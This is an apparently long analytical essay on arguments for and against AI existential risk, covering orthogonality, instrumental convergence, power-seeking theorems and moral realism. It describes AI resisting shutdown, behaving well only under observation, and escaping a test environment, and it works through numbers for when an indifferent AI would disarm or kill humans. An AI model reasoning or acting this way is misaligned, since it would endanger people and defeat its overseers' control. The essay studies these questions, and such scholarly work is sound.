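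Torres's reply shows that the danger doesn't require a desire to dominate, but it doesn't show that AI systems are likely to have goals that conflict with human survival. Hawking tried to supply part of that argument when a biologist put the evolutionary objection to him. He agreed that a designed AI could in principle have any goals, but appealed to instrumental convergence, which itself needs defending.

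### Whether AI systems are evolving after all

Zador and LeCun's reassurance depends on AI not being a product of natural selection. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, disputes this. In his view, companies and armed forces will keep the AI systems that help them beat their rivals and will discard the rest, and this will favour systems that are deceptive and seek power.

In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), the philosopher Maarten Boudry answers him with the example of dogs. Boudry agrees that AI systems vary, descend from earlier versions and succeed or fail according to their traits, which meets a minimal definition of natural selection. The same is true of dogs, yet most dogs are friendly because people decide which ones breed. Boudry thinks that only blind selection tends to produce selfishness, and that people still control how AI systems are selected. He accepts that superintelligent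 AIs competing in the wild could become very dangerous.

Boudry goes further in *What Does AI Want?* and argues that present systems don't have goals in the sense that animals do, only narrow targets that depend on the task, and that they do nothing without instructions. A reader commenting on the essay mentions the OpenAI agents that broke out of a closed test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face in 2026. The incident suggests that a system can do serious damage while pursuing a narrow target, though it does not show that the agents had an animal's drive to survive.

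Boudry's critics, three biologists and AI scholars, object that developers will be able to select only for an AI's outward behaviour, since nobody will understand what is happening inside it. Boudry replies that dog breeders were in the same position for thousands of years. But a sufficiently intelligent AI, unlike a dog, might work out when developers are testing it and behave accordingly. Selecting for good behaviour could then produce an AI that behaves well only under observation.

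### What humans have done to other species

Premise 2 is a claim about history, and the record is mixed. In 2019 the intergovernmental biodiversity panel IPBES estimated that humans had driven at least 680 vertebrate species to extinction since 1500, and that about a million animal and plant species now face extinction. On land the biggest cause is land use, such as clearing land for farming, and in the sea it is fishing. This fits the indifference version well. Most of these species disappeared, or are disappearing, because people wanted the land or the catch, and rarely because they hated the species.

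Humans have also worked to save other species. *How many bird and mammal extinctions has recent conservation action prevented?* (Bolam et al., 2021) estimated that conservation had prevented 28 to 48 bird and mammal extinctions since 1993. Over the same period, 15 bird and mammal species went extinct or probably did. Since 1973, the US Endangered Species Act has required federal agencies to avoid actions that would jeopardise the survival of a listed species. By 2024, protected areas covered about 17.6% of the world's land and 8.4% of its oceans, although formal protection is not always effective in practice.

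Humans have also protected gorillas, the species in Russell's example. Mountain gorillas nearly died out in the 1980s, and conservation has brought their numbers back to around 1,000, according to Information Matters. So it is not a general rule that humans treat less intelligent species as dispensable.

Still, few people would want to live under a superintelligence that treated us as we treat the species we protect. Conservation mostly protects species rather than individuals, and reserve managers may shoot animals when there are too many. Conservationists count a thousand surviving gorillas as a success, and by the same standard, an AI that kept only a thousand humans alive in a reserve would have saved humanity. People also slaughter tens of billions of land animals for food every year, including pigs, which are among the more intelligent farm animals.

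It is unclear what any of this has to do with intelligence. The Americans who passed the Endangered Species Act were not a more intelligent species than those who had shot the last wild passenger pigeons a few generations earlier. They had more scientific knowledge, more money and different laws, and had heard arguments that earlier generations had not.

### Singer's expanding circle

The philosopher Peter Singer thinks that reasoned argument has helped widen the range of beings humans care about. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), he starts from the altruism that evolution gave humans and other social animals, which favours relatives and members of one's own group. He argues that creatures that can reason and talk then have to justify their conduct to one another. "I should get more because I am me" will not persuade the rest of the group, so people look for reasons that others could accept,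 which means treating similar interests alike.

Once people accept that principle within their own group, it is hard to explain why it shouldn't apply to outsiders. A foreigner's pain is as bad as a neighbour's, and membership of another tribe looks like a poor reason for ignoring it. Singer argues that membership of another species is just as poor a reason, because what matters is whether a being can suffer. On this view, reasoning is like an escalator that may take people further than they intended to go.

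If Singer is right, a better reasoner might care about more kinds of beings, and a superintelligence might care about all beings that can suffer, including humans. This is the best argument for restraint from the history of human conduct.

However, Singer's escalator starts with humans who already care about some other beings and who live among equals whose cooperation they need and to whom they have to justify themselves. Reasoning then makes their concern more consistent. A machine may not start with that concern or that dependence on others. An agent that cares about no one is not being inconsistent when it ignores a stranger's pain, and a superintelligence that could do without human cooperation would not need to persuade us of anything. The problem of the amoralist, someone who understands morality but doesn't care about it, is whether reason alone could still move such an agent.

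Concern for animals may also have grown partly because societies were becoming richer and safer, which makes generosity easier. And clever people have always been able to find reasons for excluding others from moral concern.

### Whether more intelligent people behave better

If intelligence made people kinder, one would expect more intelligent people to be kinder than others. Researchers have studied cooperation, callousness, diet and the conduct of professional ethicists, and have found effects that are mostly small or have other explanations.

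The clearest effect is on cooperation. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, divided participants into groups with higher and lower scores on a reasoning test. Within each group, people repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma for money. Each player does better in a single round by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate. The groups began with similar rates of cooperation. The rate rose in the higher-scoring groups until nearly everyone was cooperating, and fell in the lower-scoring groups.

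The difference between the groups disappeared when the game was likely to end sooner, because future rounds were then worth less and defection was more profitable. The more intelligent players seem to have been better at seeing when cooperation benefited them, and their cooperation depended on the consequences for themselves. The same skill would lead a superintelligence to restrain itself only when doing so served its interests.

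Studies of psychopathy, which combines callousness with manipulation and impulsiveness, test more directly whether intelligent people care about others. In *Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems*, Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues (2019) combined the results of earlier studies and found a correlation of −0.07 between intelligence and psychopathy. More intelligent people were very slightly less psychopathic on average, but differences in intelligence accounted for only about half of one per cent of the variation in psychopathy, so high intelligence does little to rule it out.

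Diet comes closest to showing how people treat less intelligent creatures. *IQ in childhood and vegetarianism in adulthood* (Gale et al., 2007) followed 8,170 people born in Britain in 1970 who had taken intelligence tests at age ten. By age 30, 366 of them (4.5%) called themselves vegetarian, although about a third of these also ate fish or chicken. The odds of being vegetarian were 38% higher for each additional standard deviation of childhood IQ (about 15 points), or 20% higher after adjusting for sex, social class and education.

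A 20% increase in the odds is small in absolute terms. If 4.5% of people with average IQ were vegetarian, about 5.4% of people with IQs 15 points higher would be, so nearly all of the higher-IQ group would still eat meat. Some of the vegetarians may also have avoided meat for their own health, or because they had more vegetarian friends.

Ethics professors have spent years thinking about what is right. For *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed almost 600 American professors, including ethicists, other philosophers and academics in other fields. Regularly eating the meat of mammals was rated morally bad by 60% of the ethicists, 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the academics in other fields. Yet 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the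 academics in other fields.

Schwitzgebel and Rust also looked at behavior such as voting, giving to charity, donating blood, answering students' emails and keeping in touch with their mothers. Overall, the ethicists behaved no better than their colleagues. The study compares people by profession, not intelligence, so it is little help in judging whether intelligence improves conduct. It does suggest that people can reach a stricter moral view by careful reasoning and still eat the same food as everyone else.

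### From people to machines

Even if these studies had found that the most intelligent people were by far the kindest, it would be risky to expect the same of an AI. Nearly all the people studied had grown up in families, could feel some sympathy and shame, and depended on others who could punish them for behaving badly. Intelligence might make such people behave better by helping them to act on feelings they already have, or to foresee the consequences they would face for bad behaviour. There is no obvious reason to expect the same correlation in an AI that had no such feelings and faced no such consequences.

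For comparison, people with better memories also tend to reason better. A database can store more than any person could remember, but it cannot reason. The two abilities go together in humans because of how human brains develop, and nobody would use that correlation to predict what a database can do. The researchers also studied only humans, and a superintelligence would by definition be far more intelligent than any of them.

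Language models may be a partial exception, because they learn from human writing and could pick up human attitudes along with knowledge. Any kindness or contempt they had would then come from that writing, and a more intelligent system that learned in some other way might have neither.

Pessimists also need to be cautious about generalising from human behaviour, because humans are the only species that has ever had this much power over the others, and their evolutionary history shaped how they use it. Ngo admits that his arguments about the goals of AI may rely too much on anthropomorphism, though he is unsure how anyone could reason about generally intelligent systems without it. The examples of gorillas and ants do show that a more capable species can ruin a less capable one without wishing it any harm. Whether an AI would have a reason to do the same to humans depends on what it wanted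 and what it needed to get it.

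## The argument that an indifferent AI would have reason to remove humans

The best-known argument for expecting harm from a superintelligence doesn't require the AI to despise people or to want to rule them. It has four steps:

1. A superintelligence could have a final goal that gives no weight to human beings.
2. Resources, security and continued existence help an agent to achieve almost any large goal.
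3. Humans use resources that the AI could use instead, and they could interfere with it.
4. So removing humans would help the AI to achieve its goal.

The first step of the argument comes from the orthogonality thesis, and the second comes from instrumental convergence. Even if every step is right, the argument shows only that an indifferent AI would have *a* reason to remove humans. Agents often have a reason to do something but don't do it, because it would take too many resources or be too risky.

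### Why a superintelligence could want almost anything

An obvious objection to the first step is the argument from moral insight, that a superintelligence would see what is right and want to do it. This objection fails if Hume was right that beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone, but Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis holds even if Hume was wrong. If moral beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might still have other desires strong enough to override them. It might also be extremely intelligent and never form those beliefs. Or it might work so differently from a human mind that it has nothing like a human belief or desire, yet still steer events towards a goal very effectively.

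The possibility that desires could override moral beliefs is the hardest to dismiss, because people often do what they sincerely believe is wrong. Anyone who rejects the thesis has to explain why this could never happen in a more intelligent mind.

Armstrong sets moral philosophy aside and asks what someone who denies the thesis would have to believe. If they think a superintelligence couldn't have a certain goal, such as making paperclips, they must hold that no efficient algorithm for pursuing that goal can exist in the real world. It follows that a human society with a million years, huge resources and every incentive to build such an algorithm would fail, and that no training or evolution could produce one. It also follows that even a rich and determined human society could not pursue the goal efficiently itself, which Armstrong thinks contradicts everything we know about human nature.

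He also makes an argument about oracles, which are superintelligent AIs that only answer questions, and do so accurately. Suppose somebody connects an oracle to a less intelligent agent that wants paperclips. The agent asks what would happen if it took each of the actions open to it, then takes the one that leads to the most paperclips. Together they make up a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. So if such a maximiser is impossible, nobody could build an oracle.

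Someone could accept that, because if great intelligence brings morality, a superintelligent adviser might see what the paperclip agent was doing and refuse to help, so it would not be an oracle in Armstrong's sense. This position is consistent but odd. Any superintelligence has to be able to predict the results of its own actions, and anyone who holds this position must say that nobody could ever use that ability for a different goal.

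Armstrong thinks the idea of moral convergence is appealing partly because of the words people use. It sounds plausible that all rational beings would follow the same morality, but ridiculous that "all human-designed superefficient algorithms would accomplish the same task". He quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. But a chess computer has no information about hunger, and a defender of moral insight could say that only a mind with general knowledge would notice the problem.

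Armstrong concedes that his arguments don't prove the thesis for agents people could actually build, and just make it more likely. But the first step needs only a possibility, and it is hard to see what would rule that out if "intelligence" means skill at achieving goals.

### What almost any goal would require

People might expect an AI with a harmless goal to be harmless. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that it might not be, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design would share certain "drives". By this he meant tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. On his list, a goal-seeking system would:

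- model its own workings and improve itself;
- clarify its goals, express them as a utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a number) and try to act as a rational economic agent;
- protect that function from modification, and its way of measuring success from corruption;
- protect itself from harm;
- acquire resources and use them efficiently.

Bostrom's list is similar, but he thinks the word "drive" is misleading. Most people feel no drive to file their tax returns, but they do it because failing to file would get in the way of other things they want. An AI could acquire resources for the same kind of reason. It also wouldn't need to value its own life to resist a shutdown. If its goal lies partly in the future, it can usually do more for that goal if it still exists. Which copy of the software survived might not even matter, as long as some copy kept working towards the goal.

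An AI's pursuit of resources matters most for human survival. Bostrom argues that even an AI with a modest goal could keep acquiring resources after it had enough. His example is an AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it still can't be perfectly certain that it counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specification, so it keeps checking and gathers more resources to check more thoroughly. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the AI continues as long as no other action has a higher expected value.

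The reply works only if the AI loses nothing it cares about by checking more. If it placed even a small value on leaving the world as it was, it would stop after a few checks. The example shows that a limited goal isn't automatically safe, but it also suggests that a fairly small addition to the goal could greatly change what the AI does.

Bostrom makes exceptions for agents that lack the technology to gather resources efficiently or that face rivals of similar strength, since they may find that expansion isn't worth the effort. His argument applies best to a single superintelligence with no serious opposition. Such an AI could launch one self-copying spacecraft and, without further effort, gradually collect the resources of a large part of the observable universe.

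The philosopher Nate Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means for resources to "promote" a goal, and that neither of the main kinds of account supports Bostrom's conclusion. One response is to assume that the AI picks whatever has the highest expected value for its goal. That makes the argument precise, but it is a substantial assumption about how an AI would make decisions.

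### Yudkowsky and Soares's version

Bostrom and Armstrong write mostly about which agents are possible. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares make a claim about the systems companies are likely to build with methods similar to today's.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers grow modern AI rather than craft it. Training can make a system behave well, but many different sets of preferences could produce the same good behaviour. They compare this with evolution, which favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food and so left humans with a taste for sweetness. Humans then invented sweeteners that satisfy the taste but provide almost no energy. Similarly, an AI trained to be helpful might come to want something that only accompanied helpfulness during training, and a superintelligence could get it in a form that did not involve people.

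Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know what a superintelligent AI would want. They think this hardly matters, because living, free humans would rarely be the most efficient way for it to get what it wanted. They argue that it would have reason to remove humans because it could use the resources they depend on, and because they might interfere with it, including by building a second superintelligence to compete with it.

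This gives a reason to expect bad goals, which the orthogonality thesis alone does not. Its strength depends largely on the comparison with evolution. Evolution could not look ahead to the invention of sweeteners, whereas developers can anticipate some problems, test for them and change the training. But developers mostly see how a system behaves, not why. The comparison also does not show how far an AI's preferences would drift. Humans like sweeteners, but most still eat real food and many still want children. An AI that drifted only that far might keep some concern for people, and even a little concern could affect what it did.

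### A worked example

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that an AI wants to produce as many units of something as possible. If it leaves humans alone, there is a 98% chance that it will produce 100 units and a 2% chance that people will stop it before it produces any. The expected value of restraint is therefore 98 units. If it tries to remove humans and succeeds, it can also use their land and energy and will produce 101 units, but if the attempt fails, it will produce none.

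If the chance of failure is *p*, the AI does better by removing humans only if 101 × (1 − *p*) is greater than 98, so *p* must be below 3/101, or just under 3%. An AI with no concern for people would leave them alone if it thought the attempt had a 4% chance of failing.

Now suppose that the AI also values human survival, and that this is worth *w* units to it. Restraint is then worth 98 + *w*. If removal carries no risk, it is worth 101, so it pays only when *w* is below 3. When there is some risk, the weight needed to protect people is smaller:

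| Chance that the attempt fails | Expected units from removal | Value on human survival that makes restraint better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 101 | more than 3 |
| 1% | 99.99 | more than about 2 |
| 2% | 98.98 | more than 1 |
| 3% | 97.97 | none needed |

The table allows for the fact that people would survive a failed attempt, so the AI would still get *w* in that case.

Greater intelligence would probably make the AI better at planning an attempt to remove people, and so less likely to fail. But it would also make the AI harder to stop if it left people alone, so it would have less to fear from them. If nobody could stop it, restraint would be worth 100 units instead of 98. Removing people would then gain it only one unit, and it would spare them if *w* were more than 1.

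Other numbers lead to very different results. If taking over everything that humans use would double the AI's output to 200 units, removal would be the better choice even with a 50% chance of failure. *w* would have to be more than 102 to prevent an attempt that carried no risk. Trade would also change the result by making living humans useful, as would deterrence by increasing the AI's losses from an attack.

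So what the AI does depends on how much power it has, how much it could gain, and how much weight it gives to people. We can infer something about its power from its intelligence, but if the orthogonality thesis is true, we may not be able to infer anything about the weight it gives to people.

### What the theorems about power show

Several researchers have tried to replace informal arguments for instrumental convergence with proofs. The best-known attempt is *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). It models an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each, set by a reward function. The agent's power in a state is roughly how much reward it could collect from there onwards, averaged over the reward functions it might have.

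Turner and colleagues then prove that, under certain conditions, the best plan for most reward functions is one that keeps more options open. Here, "most" means most of the reward functions produced by shuffling a given set of rewards among the states in every possible way.

Suppose that an agent must end up in one of three states, and in one of them it is switched off for good. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these states. Being off has the highest reward in two of the six, so the agent does better by avoiding shutdown in the other four. With more states to choose from, being off is best even less often. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raised the guaranteed minimum share of shuffled reward functions for one small model from half to three-quarters. They suggest that perhaps only one reward function in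 a million would favour dying immediately in the video game Pac-Man.

These are counts of reward functions, not probabilities that a real AI would resist shutdown. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which includes the original result and extends the theory to learned behaviour, explicitly defines "tend to" to mean that the best plans include an action for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues also suggested that a far-sighted agent would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. This claim matters most for human survival, but they offered it as a conjecture.

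The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the results show very little about danger. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he asks what would happen if designers replaced the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave and where it can only count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. So either the danger is very easy to fix, or a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same. If it can see that, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do, in the original argument about shutdown as well.

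Thorstad makes a related point about himself. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, but he would rob her if we swapped the values he puts on these outcomes. If we added blackmail and murder to the options, the great majority of ways to shuffle his values among them would favour some crime. This doesn't make him likely to become a criminal, because his values came from his genes and upbringing, not from a shuffle. Similarly, we would have to know how training shaped an AI's values to learn anything about its likely behaviour.

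This criticism of the theorems seems right, but it doesn't refute the informal argument. An AI that wants paperclips has a reason to avoid being shut off, because fewer paperclips would then be made. This reason doesn't depend on how many states there are.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Dmitri Gallow takes a different approach, with mixed results. He imagines an agent called Sia, whose desires are selected at random, and uses decision theory to work out what rationality alone would incline her to do. She would be somewhat biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping her current desires. She would also be biased towards choices that give her more choices later, but this can conflict with leaving less to chance, because having more choices later can make the future less predictable. When asked about such a case in an online discussion of the draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*,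 Gallow replied that he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

Killing everyone might not preserve options, either. Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that disempowering humans could remove some options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. Gallow accepts that people may object to how he spreads probabilities over Sia's desires, but he wants them to propose an alternative. The objection has some force because real desires are more orderly than random ones. Anyone who likes paperclips, for example, will like most worlds that are full of them.

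Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea that agents would seek power. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), he defines an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities for those outcomes. He proves that if one option extends this range in every direction, an agent that maximises expected utility and has randomly generated goals is practically certain to choose it. Gaining money or computing power might come close to being such an option, because either can help with almost any project.

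Most real choices involve trade-offs, though, and Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of options by power will predict what such agents do. His proof works for any number of outcomes above two. With four outcomes, it compares these options:

- Option A lets the agent rule out any one outcome, and each of the others then has a probability of 1/3.
- Option B lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, and each of the others then has a probability of 1/6.

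An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with the other three will prefer option A, because it guarantees a good result, while option B has a 1/6 chance of the bad one. An agent that wants one outcome and thinks the others worthless will prefer option B, because it gives a 1/2 chance of success instead of 1/3. Nobody can predict which option an agent will choose without knowing something about its goals.

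The exception is an agent that could get absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney shows that nearly every agent of the kind he studies would find such power attractive, unless it already expected to do very well or the attempt would require giving up too much. His results therefore give more reason to worry about a superintelligence without rivals than about one AI among many. He doesn't claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals.

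### From seeking power to killing everyone

Thorstad distinguishes three claims that people often conflate: that power would be useful for many goals, that intelligent agents are likely to pursue it, and that they are likely to pursue it so far that humanity would permanently lose control of its future if they succeeded. The case for catastrophe depends on the third claim, and Thorstad concludes that the usual arguments do not establish it.

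Thorstad says more money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. In the worked example above, his *w* is high. But a pure paperclip maximiser has no such concerns and would rob the bank. So the robbery example shows that an agent won't necessarily do something just because it is useful, and we still need to know what else the AI would care about.

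One agent can gain power without another losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings just by suggesting them, so each has absolute power over the pizza. When agents want different things and won't give way, they gain power at least partly at one another's expense, but Tarsney leaves open exactly when an agent would have reason to disempower others.

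Even an AI that wanted to disempower people might not need to kill them. Suppose the AI in the worked example could also take control of weapons and off switches and leave everyone alive. This plan has a 0.5% chance of failing and secures the AI's 100 units if it works, so its expected value is 99.5. Killing everyone, with a 2% chance of failure, has an expected value of 98.98. Both are better than doing nothing, but the AI would do best to disarm people and let them live.

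But people would not be safe for long. Once they could no longer resist, the AI could kill them without risk and gain one more unit. It would do so unless it valued their survival more than that unit. Taking power is different from extermination, but it can remove the AI's main reason not to kill people.

### From possible to likely

As discussed earlier, a combination of intelligence and goals can be possible without being likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* reports a small poll on what the orthogonality thesis implies. Of 16 respondents, 14 chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. With different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny, and the essay's anonymous author admits that some people may have misread the options, but the results suggest that even people who discuss the thesis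 often disagree about what it claims.

The essay also points out that Bostrom himself expects some relationship between intelligence and goals. He wrote in 2012 that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, like making paperclips, than one with human-like values. That was a reasonable guess when people imagined programmers writing the goal by hand. It is less obvious for a system trained on human writing, because the system picks up many human concerns and it might be hard to make paperclips its only goal.

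The essay's most persuasive reason for expecting intelligent AI to have decent goals is that nearly all developers want an AI that won't wipe out the world. So if motives compatible with human life turn out to be about as easy to give an AI as any others, most AI systems will have them. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that such motives are about as easy to give, and no argument about possible minds can settle the question.

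Thorstad thinks language models give some grounds for optimism. In a scenario of Stuart Russell's, people ask a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives everyone on Earth tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This counts against the worry that an AI would do terrible things because it took an instruction too literally. But the model was only answering a question, and its answer is evidence that it can make sound moral judgements, not that it is motivated to act on them.

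In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, doubts that useful AI systems would have to be maximisers. A system could run a company's social media accounts or make a supermarket more profitable by following learned patterns, without looking for strange new ways to increase profits, such as manipulating everyone's brains. If maximisers are as dangerous as people fear, customers would have a reason to avoid them, since even the smaller accidents would be costly. Since she wrote this, developers have worked hard to build agents that carry out long tasks on their own, so there is clearly strong demand for goal-directed AI. But an AI can carry out a long task well without using every possible means.

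Grace also doubts that a small error in an AI's values would be disastrous. Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile, so leaving out one part of it, such as our dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace compares this with faces. A face without a nose looks terrible, but AI systems that learn from photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. They make smaller mistakes, and an AI that learned human values equally well might be fine. She makes an exception for the possibility that training produces an AI that understands its situation and only pretends to have the values its developers want, since its real values could then be almost anything.

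Some goals would also give an AI little reason to take over. An AI that cares mainly about winning its current timed chess game shouldn't spend time accumulating resources. Taking over the world also requires a lot of effort. Grace would like some good romance, for example, and controlling the universe would help a little, but it would be an absurd way to find it. An AI might need much less effort to take over, but she thinks people who expect catastrophe need to show that it would need so little that taking over would be its best plan.

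Whether an AI could destroy us depends on how far ahead of us it is. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, and Grace infers that an AI somewhat more intelligent than one person probably couldn't develop better weapons by itself. That is a good reason to doubt that the first AI to exceed human ability could destroy us. The argument is weaker for a superintelligence as Bostrom defines it, or for millions of AI systems working together, and Grace agrees that enough of them probably could take over. Overall, she thought in 2022 that the danger was a reasonable concern, but she did not see how anyone could conclude that catastrophe was overwhelmingly likely.

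Grace ends by testing the argument on corporations, which pursue goals, can do things far beyond any individual, seek power and don't share all our values. The argument about AI seems to apply to them almost word for word, yet hardly anyone expects corporations to exterminate humanity. One reply is that corporations consist of people, who can restrain them. Grace answers that anyone making the argument about AI should then mention this difference and show that it matters. It matters a good deal in the worked example, because a company that removed all humans would have no staff or customers and would produce nothing. An AI that still needed people to run power stations and make computer chips would have a similar reason for restraint, but would lose it once machines could do the work.

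## The argument that a superior mind would know what is right and do it

The argument that an AI would wipe out humanity through indifference assumes that a superintelligence could give people no weight. Many people doubt this. They expect anything so far above human intelligence to realise that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and to stop making paperclips.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has challenged the pessimists' story of a paperclip maximiser that masters human moral philosophy to deceive people but never uses what it learned to question its own goal. He accepts that this could happen but denies that it obviously would.

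In full, the argument has six premises:

1. There are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks.
2. It is possible to know them.
3. A superintelligence would know them.
4. Whoever knows them has some motivation to act on them.
5. In a superintelligence, that motivation would outweigh any other.
6. These truths forbid destroying humanity.

The last premise could be false, since the true morality might not favour human beings, but it matters only if the other five hold.

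### From Socrates to superintelligence

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that nobody knowingly chooses the worse of two actions. People who seem to do so have misjudged which is worse, because a nearby pleasure looks bigger than it is. If Socrates is right, all wrongdoing comes from ignorance, and a mind that knew enough would never do wrong.

Immanuel Kant held in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that the moral law applies to every rational being, not only to humans, and that a perfectly rational will would always follow it. Humans experience the law as a command because they also have inclinations, which often conflict with it. A superintelligence with an overwhelming desire for paperclips would also have a very strong inclination, so Kant's view supports the optimists less than it may seem to.

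The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, gives the modern argument a compact form, which he calls the Moral Realism Tall Order. It combines three claims:

- Moral realism is true.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what the moral truths are.
- Any such agent that knows them will act on them.

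If all three claims hold, Häggström writes, we live in a "beautifully benign" world, whose laws guarantee that any sufficiently intelligent arrangement of matter will work towards the good. He doubts that we do. But he concedes that the Tall Order would defeat most of his own argument that a paperclip maximiser would keep its goal, because that argument assumes such a goal can be stable in a superintelligent mind. He had listed moral realism among four challenges to the standard theory of AI goals in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019).

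The philosopher Maria Sekatskaya (2026) offers a more hopeful version in *Against Coercion*. She thinks developers cannot control a superintelligence by force for long, and looks for ways it might come to share human values voluntarily. One possibility is that humans and AI both discover the same objective moral values.

### Whether there are moral truths

Moral realists accept the first premise, and Sekatskaya explains their view by comparing moral truths with mathematical ones. A human, an AI and an extraterrestrial who each prove a theorem correctly will reach the same result, whatever they are made of. If moral truths are like that, she says, there is "a decent chance" that humans and AI will agree about moral values. She goes no further because it would still be unclear what the true values are and how anyone discovers them.

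Anti-realists deny that there are objective moral truths, but they disagree about what people are doing when they make moral claims. Error theorists think people are trying to describe objective moral facts and failing, because there are none. Expressivists think that people who call an act wrong are mainly expressing an attitude towards it.

If the anti-realists are right that no act is objectively wrong, greater intelligence could make an AI less likely to share our moral beliefs. Häggström points out that intelligence involves avoiding false beliefs as well as acquiring true ones. A very intelligent agent is less likely than a foolish one to believe that the moon is green cheese. Good reasoning may likewise lead a superintelligence to reject the belief that killing everyone is objectively wrong.

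Anti-realists can still care a great deal about human survival. Häggström doubts moral realism and says he argues about ethics almost every day. He cites Simon Blackburn, a philosopher who defends expressivism and is as certain as any realist that stamping on babies is wrong. If there are no moral truths, extinction would be just as terrible by our standards, but we would have one less reason to expect a machine to adopt them.

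Even if there are moral truths, whether a superintelligence would act on them depends on what kind of truths they are. Häggström imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to win at the board game Go. If "wrong" means "reduces the balance of pleasure over suffering in the world", the AI could work out that killing everyone is wrong about as easily as any other fact about the world. Häggström expects its reaction to be "Yes, but so what", since it only cares about winning at Go. He gets the same result if "wrong" means "breaks the Ten Commandments".

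So the premises are in tension. If moral truths are ordinary facts about pain and pleasure, a superintelligence could easily know them, but it is hard to see why they would motivate an agent that did not already care about pain. If they are a special kind of truth that any mind must care about, it is harder to explain how anyone discovers them.

### Whether anyone could know them

Evolutionary debunking arguments challenge the premise that people can know moral truths. Natural selection favoured ancestors who looked after their children and cooperated with their group. It would have done so whether or not there were moral truths, so it would be a coincidence if the resulting moral beliefs were true.

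Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that debunking arguments affect both how researchers should pose the problem of giving AI suitable values and what would count as solving it. An AI that learned its ethics from human writing would be learning from the beliefs that these arguments call into question. An AI that ignored human beliefs would avoid this problem, but it is unclear what evidence it would use instead.

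A realist can reply that the same argument would also rule out knowledge of advanced mathematics. People did not evolve to prove theorems about infinite sets, but they can, because natural selection gave them a general ability to reason. Perhaps that ability also lets them discover moral truths. It has led people to overcome some attitudes that evolution probably encouraged, such as hostility to outsiders.

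This is a reasonable reply, but mathematicians, unlike moral philosophers, can check each step of a proof and usually agree about whether it works. Sekatskaya notes that experts still disagree about the basic principles of ethics and about cases such as euthanasia and lying for a good cause. This disagreement makes the comparison with mathematics less reassuring, though it doesn't show that there are no moral truths to find.

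### Whether a superintelligence would know them

If people can know moral truths, a superintelligence would presumably know more of them. It would be strange for a mind to master physics, medicine and law but be hopeless at ethics. Language models already discuss moral questions about as fluently as other subjects.

Aaronson offers some historical evidence, which Dung repeats. Very few of the great scientists and intellectuals of the 20th century supported the Nazis, although much of the German population did. Intellectual ability may have helped these thinkers see what was wrong with Nazi ideology.

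The evidence is weak, however. The Nazi government dismissed Jewish academics in 1933, so many of the scientists who left had been forced out and had an obvious reason to oppose the regime. Other brilliant scientists supported it. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who had both won the Nobel Prize in physics, campaigned for a "German physics" free of Jewish influence.

A contributor to *Superintelligence 9*, an online reading-group discussion of Bostrom's book, suggests more generally that a superintelligence would acquire many true beliefs, but not necessarily in the areas we would like. Its knowledge would depend partly on what it had reason to investigate. A paperclip maximiser would have good reason to learn what people believe about morality, because this would help it predict them, but less reason to find out whether those beliefs are true.

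Even if a superior mind did investigate what is right, better reasoning might not be enough to find the answer. Reasoning can remove contradictions from a set of moral beliefs, but a consistent set can still be false. Two minds that started with different moral beliefs could both reason without error and end up with different, consistent moralities. Realists who think reason can also grasp new moral truths directly will reject this argument, but they then have to explain why excellent human reasoners so often disagree about what those truths are.

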